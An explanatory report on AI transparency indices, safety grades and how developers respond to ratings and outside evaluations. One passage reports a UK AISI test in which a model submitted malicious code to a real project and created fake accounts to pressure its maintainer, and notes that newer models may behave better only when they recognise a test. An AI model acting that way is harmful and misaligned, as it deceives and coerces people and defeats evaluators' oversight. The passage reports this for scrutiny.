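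The most surprising gap is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. To earn the point, a developer had to give an overlap figure for every ability test it reported and explain its method, such as searching the training data for matching strings of words. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results at release, but their customers had no reliable way to judge how much overlap had inflated the scores.

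Outsiders also found it hard to repeat the tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough code and prompts to make their ability tests reproducible, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Anthropic replied that it used standard public tests, but Stanford CRFM pointed out that Anthropic had added its own instructions to at least one of them and had not published the exact implementation.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall isn't a precise measure of declining openness, because the questions, the companies and the method of collecting information all changed. Individual cases are more convincing evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that provided its computing power. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4.

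These results describe flagship models from May 2025, which are old for this industry. The December 2025 paper by Bommasani and colleagues seems to be the index's latest edition as of early December 2026. A new edition would be especially useful for seeing whether the EU's training summaries have improved disclosure about data.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed what 13 organisations disclose after launch, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that leading organisations had made significant progress in publishing information about how people use their models. The public now knows more than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

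Partnership on AI also found that developers hosting their own services can study how people use a model without compromising privacy. That removes one likely excuse for publishing nothing about use some months after general availability. The finding doesn't apply to models that people download and run on their own computers, since the developer can't see how those models are used.

### Why length is a poor measure

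Long model cards can leave out facts that would take one sentence to state. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 earned the point for risk evaluation with dozens of test results, on subjects from biological weapons to blackmail. Stanford CRFM's sample answer for computing power is one sentence, and a similar sentence from Anthropic would have earned another point. CRFM's sample answer on outside evaluators is three sentences.

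Extra pages can even make a card harder to use, because a customer may struggle to tell whether a fact was left out or is just hard to find. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of details that matter more than length. For its o3 card, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into an open-ended one to make the test harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but readers can't compare the result with other models' scores unless OpenAI explains the change clearly.

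The cards for three generally available models from the second half of 2026 have different strengths, which can't be judged by page count. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 is strong on versions and timing but has little information about training data. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has useful information about the underlying model's abilities, but the company redacted parts of the linked risk report. Google's documents for Gemini 4 Argon cover independent testing, but the model card is dated 13 days after the first selected users got access.

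Developers could make such cards much easier to compare by opening each one with a single page of short answers, in the order of the schedule. Where a developer won't disclose something, it could write "not disclosed" and give the reason. A reader could then check in a few minutes what would otherwise take hours, and the rest of the card could still be as long as the developer wanted.

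## How do developers respond to transparency ratings and audits?

Developers usually respond to a transparency rating by contesting individual points or sending the researchers more information. Some dispute the method or the version tested, and others decline to take part. A few change what they publish, though it is hard to show that the rating was the reason. Developers reply publicly to outside safety tests of their models less often, partly because they seldom have to.

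### Contesting individual scores

The best records come from the transparency index, whose researchers have sent companies their draft scores in every edition.

| Edition | Companies contacted | Wrote their own report | Companies scored | Average result of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Not requested | 10 | Eight companies contested 8.75 scores each and gained 1.25 points |
| 2024 | 19 | 14 | 14 | Companies gave new information on 16.6 indicators, worth 14.2 points |
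| 2025 | 23 | 7 | 13 | Companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points |

All ten companies replied in 2023. Google and AI21 Labs contested none of their scores, while the other eight challenged 70 scores in total and gained ten points. Bommasani and colleagues write that the challenges often came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant or why a company had missed it.

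This low success rate suggests that the scores were mostly right by the index's own rules. But the researchers were judging challenges to their own scores, and they had promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders can't assess the 60 or so challenges that failed. The researchers also encouraged companies to reply in public, as Amazon briefly did about Titan Text.

Companies did much better in 2025 than in 2023, gaining about one point for every two indicators they clarified or corrected. In 2023 they could cite only documents that were public by the cutoff date, but in 2025 they could expand their answers during the exchange. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

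The 2025 average probably covers only the seven companies that wrote reports, because 68 points divided by seven is 9.71, and no whole number of points divided by 13 gives that figure. Those seven averaged 54 points in the end, so almost a fifth of their points came from the exchange. A company that can spare staff for emails and meetings can raise its score substantially, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on companies' effort. The public also benefits, because the researchers publish each company's final answers.

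### Disputing the method or the version tested

Amazon had objected to an outside assessment before, when researchers tested its face analysis software. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the research. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then retested those companies' systems and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, both of which had large gaps between groups.

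Amazon objected in 2019 that Raji and Buolamwini had tested face analysis, which guesses attributes such as a person's gender, and not face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. It also said that they hadn't used the latest version of its product. The two technologies do differ, and a system can be poor at guessing gender but good at matching photographs. However, Amazon sold the face analysis that they had tested. Only a new test by outsiders could settle the complaint about the version.

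Amazon complained in 2019 that auditors had tested an outdated version of one product, and in 2023 that raters had judged another product too early. Developers change their products so often that they can nearly always make one of these complaints. Either complaint may be justified, but a company that makes one should say which version or date would be fair.

OpenAI has approached the problem more constructively. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests and points out that many earlier ones treated models like chatbots. A test that only asks questions could miss what a model does when it works alone with software tools. The advice is useful, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the standards outsiders use to judge the company. Evaluators can't rely on settled standards of their own, because many questions remain about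 the science of these tests and the field's independence, as *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports.

### Supplying new information

The index's researchers got much more information when they asked companies to write the reports themselves. All 14 companies that did so in 2024 disclosed something new, for a total of 233 pieces of information. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 processors for 74 days and used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, said it employed all its data workers directly, in Germany. New information accounted for about half of these three companies' points.

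OpenAI contributed much less. Its only change from 2023 was to explain that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

New information added an average of 14.2 points to companies' scores, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise in the mean score between the first two editions. This comparison is rough because the mix of companies had changed. Still, companies published facts in May 2024 that they had not published when the process began a few months earlier, many of them in reports written for the index. This is good evidence that asking companies directly can get them to disclose more.

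Something similar happened with security in 2025. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models' weights had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies made these disclosures because of the index.

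Some companies told the 2024 researchers that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said that they already shared much more with customers than with the public. Those companies had evidently already collected the information, so the work of collecting it can't fully explain why they didn't publish it.

Large companies also said that internal approval is an obstacle, because lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives may all need to approve a disclosure. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to give companies several weeks to respond and for companies to start the approvals well before a launch.

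### Declining to take part

Participation fell sharply in 2025, when only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted wrote reports. All seven had also done so the year before. The researchers scored six of the others from public documents and left out the remaining ten, though Wan and colleagues name only nine of these. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

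Three companies, which Wan and colleagues do not identify, gave these reasons:

- It did not consider itself an AI developer.
- This kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.
- Its team was too busy to write a report.

The second reason fits badly with the results. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, and they had the three highest scores in 2025. Business customers also have more use for the information than most consumers, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. Being too busy is a better excuse for a start-up than for a company the size of Microsoft or Apple, but Wan and colleagues don't say which companies gave it.

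Declining to write a report in 2025 had different consequences for different companies. xAI was still scored and tied for last place with 14 points, while Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, received no score. A company that expects a poor result might therefore reasonably decline in the hope of being left out. This incentive was stronger in 2024, when the researchers scored only the companies that wrote reports.

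#### Does taking part make a company more open?

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, while the six that didn't averaged 25. Part of the gap arose because companies know things about their models that outsiders can't find by searching. This matters most for the upstream indicators. On 59% of them, only companies that wrote reports earned the point.

Companies that volunteer for a transparency rating may have been more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this using six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something anyone could find, such as its terms of use or a log of changes. Writing a report should make little difference to these indicators, yet companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on average, and the others scored 3.5. That gap is 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. Six indicators are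 too few for a precise estimate, but a large part of the overall gap could well exist because more open companies are more likely to take part.

Taking part doesn't guarantee a good score. Anthropic wrote no report in 2025 but discussed its draft scores with the researchers at length, and finished fourth with 46 points. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote reports and scored lower.

A company that stays silent may also lose points because the researchers miss information it has published. In 2025 they searched for the six companies' documents both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, while people found information that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers used both sets of results. In 2023 they searched only by hand, so some companies may have lost points over pages that nobody found.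 Missed pages probably made little difference to Titan Text's zero on upstream indicators, because the 2025 agent found extra information on at most one upstream indicator per company.

#### Blocking or leaving an assessment

According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service, or suspend researchers who report flaws. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to protect researchers who act in good faith. This protection would help most with models that are already public, since researchers need an invitation to test a private preview.

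A company can also agree to an assessment and withdraw later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public, who learn only that a review took place. The clause may help persuade a nervous company to let evaluators in, but it also makes the absence of reported problems weaker evidence that evaluators found none.

### The AI Safety Index

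The AI Safety Index covers more than transparency, but it shows a similar pattern of participation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey the institute sent to the companies. The grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

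| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Information sharing | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

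The five companies that completed the survey averaged 1.83, and the other four averaged 0.58. As with the transparency index, this doesn't prove that answering questions improves a company's score. Z.ai completed the survey and Alibaba didn't, yet their scores differ by only 0.01.

The four companies that ignored this survey had also left the Stanford researchers to write the companies' reports in 2025, so their silence looks more like a general policy than an objection to one rating. But companies can change their minds. Z.ai had not replied to the Stanford researchers, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time that winter.

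There is less evidence of how companies reacted to the grades themselves. For *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) interviewed the institute's chair and the researcher who led its evidence collection, but quoted no company's response to its grade. OpenAI would have had grounds for a small complaint, since its grade fell from C+ to C after the winter edition although its score was only 0.02 below the usual boundary of 2.3.

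Customers should also use these grades carefully. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs. A company could have a good whistleblower policy and still release a preview with weak safeguards.

### Replies to outside safety tests

Developers seldom respond publicly and specifically to researchers who test their models for danger. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026) collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. The paper classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of them as significant risks.

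They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 risks, or 86%. Governments weren't much more active. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

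The 86% figure is probably higher than the share of risks that companies ignored, because a developer might fix a problem without announcing it or without mentioning who found it. Government institutes found problems that developers fixed before launch, for example, and developers may never have publicly credited the institutes for some of those fixes. The study is better evidence of how well outsiders can follow up a finding than of how often companies act on it. Even so, a customer deciding whether to use a model needs to know if a reported flaw is still there, and usually can't find out.

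In October 2026, Anthropic gave a fuller reply than most of these companies. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, the same month.

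Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" rather than putting all the blame on the unusual test conditions, in which internet access was on and cybersecurity safeguards were off. That was a candid response, and outsiders can compare the tester's published report with the developer's. It is less clear whether the problem has gone away. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the test but more often said that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they recognised the situation.

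*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an author at the campaign group ControlAI, raises a more basic objection to outside testing. It argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof from AI companies to outsiders, who end up having to show that a model is dangerous. The Belfer Center's results give this some support, since a documented fix rarely follows even when outsiders have reported a significant risk. But without outside tests, there might be less information. A better remedy would be to require companies to reply to each serious finding by a fixed date, saying whether they have fixed it, dispute it or accept the risk.

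### Do ratings change what companies do?

The follow-up audit of face analysis systems offers the most persuasive evidence that audits can lead developers to improve their systems. A year after the original study, the three companies it covered had greatly reduced their gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had gaps about as large as those three companies had at first. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. With only five companies, other differences between them could explain the result, but the comparison is much more informative than a rise in scores alone.

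Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison in the 2024 transparency index, with a less encouraging result. The eight developers they had already rated in 2023 scored on average only one point higher than the six they had not, so being rated before seems to have made little difference. The comparison is weak, however, because the six new developers could also read the 2023 indicators before writing their reports.

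The same researchers cite Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, an index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. To study the 2018 edition, which ranked 26 companies, Kogen read the index's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies and was useful to campaigners. Interviews can reveal motives that don't show up in scores, but people who agree to discuss an index may be the ones who took it most seriously.

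Six companies appear in all three editions of the transparency index:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | -13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | -23 |
| Mean | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |

The two companies with the lowest scores in 2023 improved the most, while the scores of the top two fell. One explanation is that a company will work to escape last place but sees little benefit in coming first. Wan and colleagues similarly think that large companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Unusually high or low scores also tend to move towards the middle by chance,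 so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation.

Some improvements in transparency didn't last. For the 2024 index, AI21 Labs disclosed for the first time that training Jurassic-2 had caused 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. For its next flagship model, Jamba, it gave no figure and referred instead to the sustainability programmes of the companies that supplied its computing power.

The AI Safety Index is meant to influence safety as well as disclosure, which is even harder. Seven companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and the July 2026 edition. Six of their scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.26, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so the small increases may mean little.

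Over a longer period, several of these companies weakened promises that the index examines. Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the 2026 edition, told Krishan that Anthropic had once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. She said that OpenAI had attached similar conditions to its promise, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs. The companies evidently worry more about falling behind a competitor than about any embarrassment from a poor grade.

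### Criticisms of ratings as measures

#### Open projects and commercial products

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases its models openly, criticised the first transparency index in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (October 2023). It argued that the index put open research projects at a disadvantage by mixing questions about transparency with questions about how a company runs a commercial product.

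The 2023 scores for BLOOMZ and GPT-4 show why an open developer might feel this way. Anyone could download BLOOMZ's weights and training data, while OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware or training data. Yet BLOOMZ scored only five points higher, 53 to 48, because OpenAI had published more about risks, safeguards and rules of use. A researcher studying how a model was made would consider BLOOMZ far more transparent than that gap suggests.

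The index's researchers reasonably reply that they want to inform customers and the wider public as well as other researchers. A person harmed by a chatbot may care more about how to complain than about its training data. Open developers still took three of the top four places in 2023, and in 2024 the median open developer earned as many downstream points as the median closed one, although open developers can't easily see how people use their models. EleutherAI's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the single total score than to the individual questions.

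#### Equal weights

Every indicator is worth one point, so disclosing who may use a model counts as much as disclosing how much computing power went into it. Any weighting is a matter of opinion, but the choice affects the ranking. If each upstream indicator in the 2023 index counted double, BLOOMZ would overtake Llama 2 for first place, with 56% to Llama 2's 52%. GPT-4 would fall to 42%, and Titan Text would still be last, with 9%.

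Yes-or-no scoring also loses information. A company that discloses its data workers' exact hourly pay gets the same point as one that barely meets the standard, and a company that just misses the standard gets nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accept this loss because simple questions leave less room for subjective judgement. Their scorers agreed on 89.4% of scores in 2025, more than in 2023, which suggests that the method is fairly reliable. The AI Safety Index allows finer distinctions, but its grades depend more on the opinions of a few reviewers.

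#### Rewards for paperwork

A company can raise its score by describing its practices more clearly, without improving them. The average score for data labour, for example, rose from 17% in 2023 to 50% in 2024. Much of the rise came from three developers that could say they used no outside data workers. The average for the other 11 was 36%, and among the developers that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI said what it paid them. A reader who saw only the overall average might greatly overestimate how much the public had learned about pay and conditions.

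Companies can also learn to write what the scorers want. In 2025 the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format. Standard formats make companies easier to compare, and IBM's score of 95 partly reflects real figures it published, such as its training costs. But the score also partly reflects how carefully IBM filled in the form, and a company that published the same facts in scattered documents could easily score lower.

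Bommasani and colleagues reject some unhelpful answers. Asked to describe the people who created its training data, AI21 Labs replied that most internet users were wealthy, younger and male, and it earned no point. The researchers also acknowledge two larger dangers, that companies may game the ratings or use a good score to draw attention away from more serious questions about their power and conduct. A Stanford team that reads documents from outside a company can do little about the second danger.

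#### Independent raters

Raters need to be independent for the same reasons as auditors. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, began working at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and explains that the team had finalised all the scores before then and that Rishi Bommasani separately reviewed Klyman's work. Another author, Percy Liang, co-founded an AI company that the index doesn't score. These disclosures are more detailed than those that usually accompany a company's system card, but people move so often between AI research and AI companies that future editions will probably face the same issue.

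#### Scores that fall when the questions change

The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025 and made some of the others harder, so a company could have published the same kind of information as in 2024 and still lost points.

The researchers had good reasons to update the questions. By 2025 many developers were training models on data generated by other models, which the original indicators hardly covered. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index, which ranks countries, changed its method several times in the 1990s and 2000s and is still widely trusted. But questions about AI models can become outdated within a year, while measures such as school enrolment and life expectancy keep much the same meaning for decades.

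Changes of method also make it hard to tell which companies responded to the rating. Some of Meta's 29-point fall in 2025 reflected less disclosure, since Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4. Amazon's score fell by two points, which could mean that it disclosed slightly less, or that it disclosed more but faced harder questions. The published totals don't show how Amazon's Nova Premier would have scored on the questions used to rate Titan Text Express in 2024.
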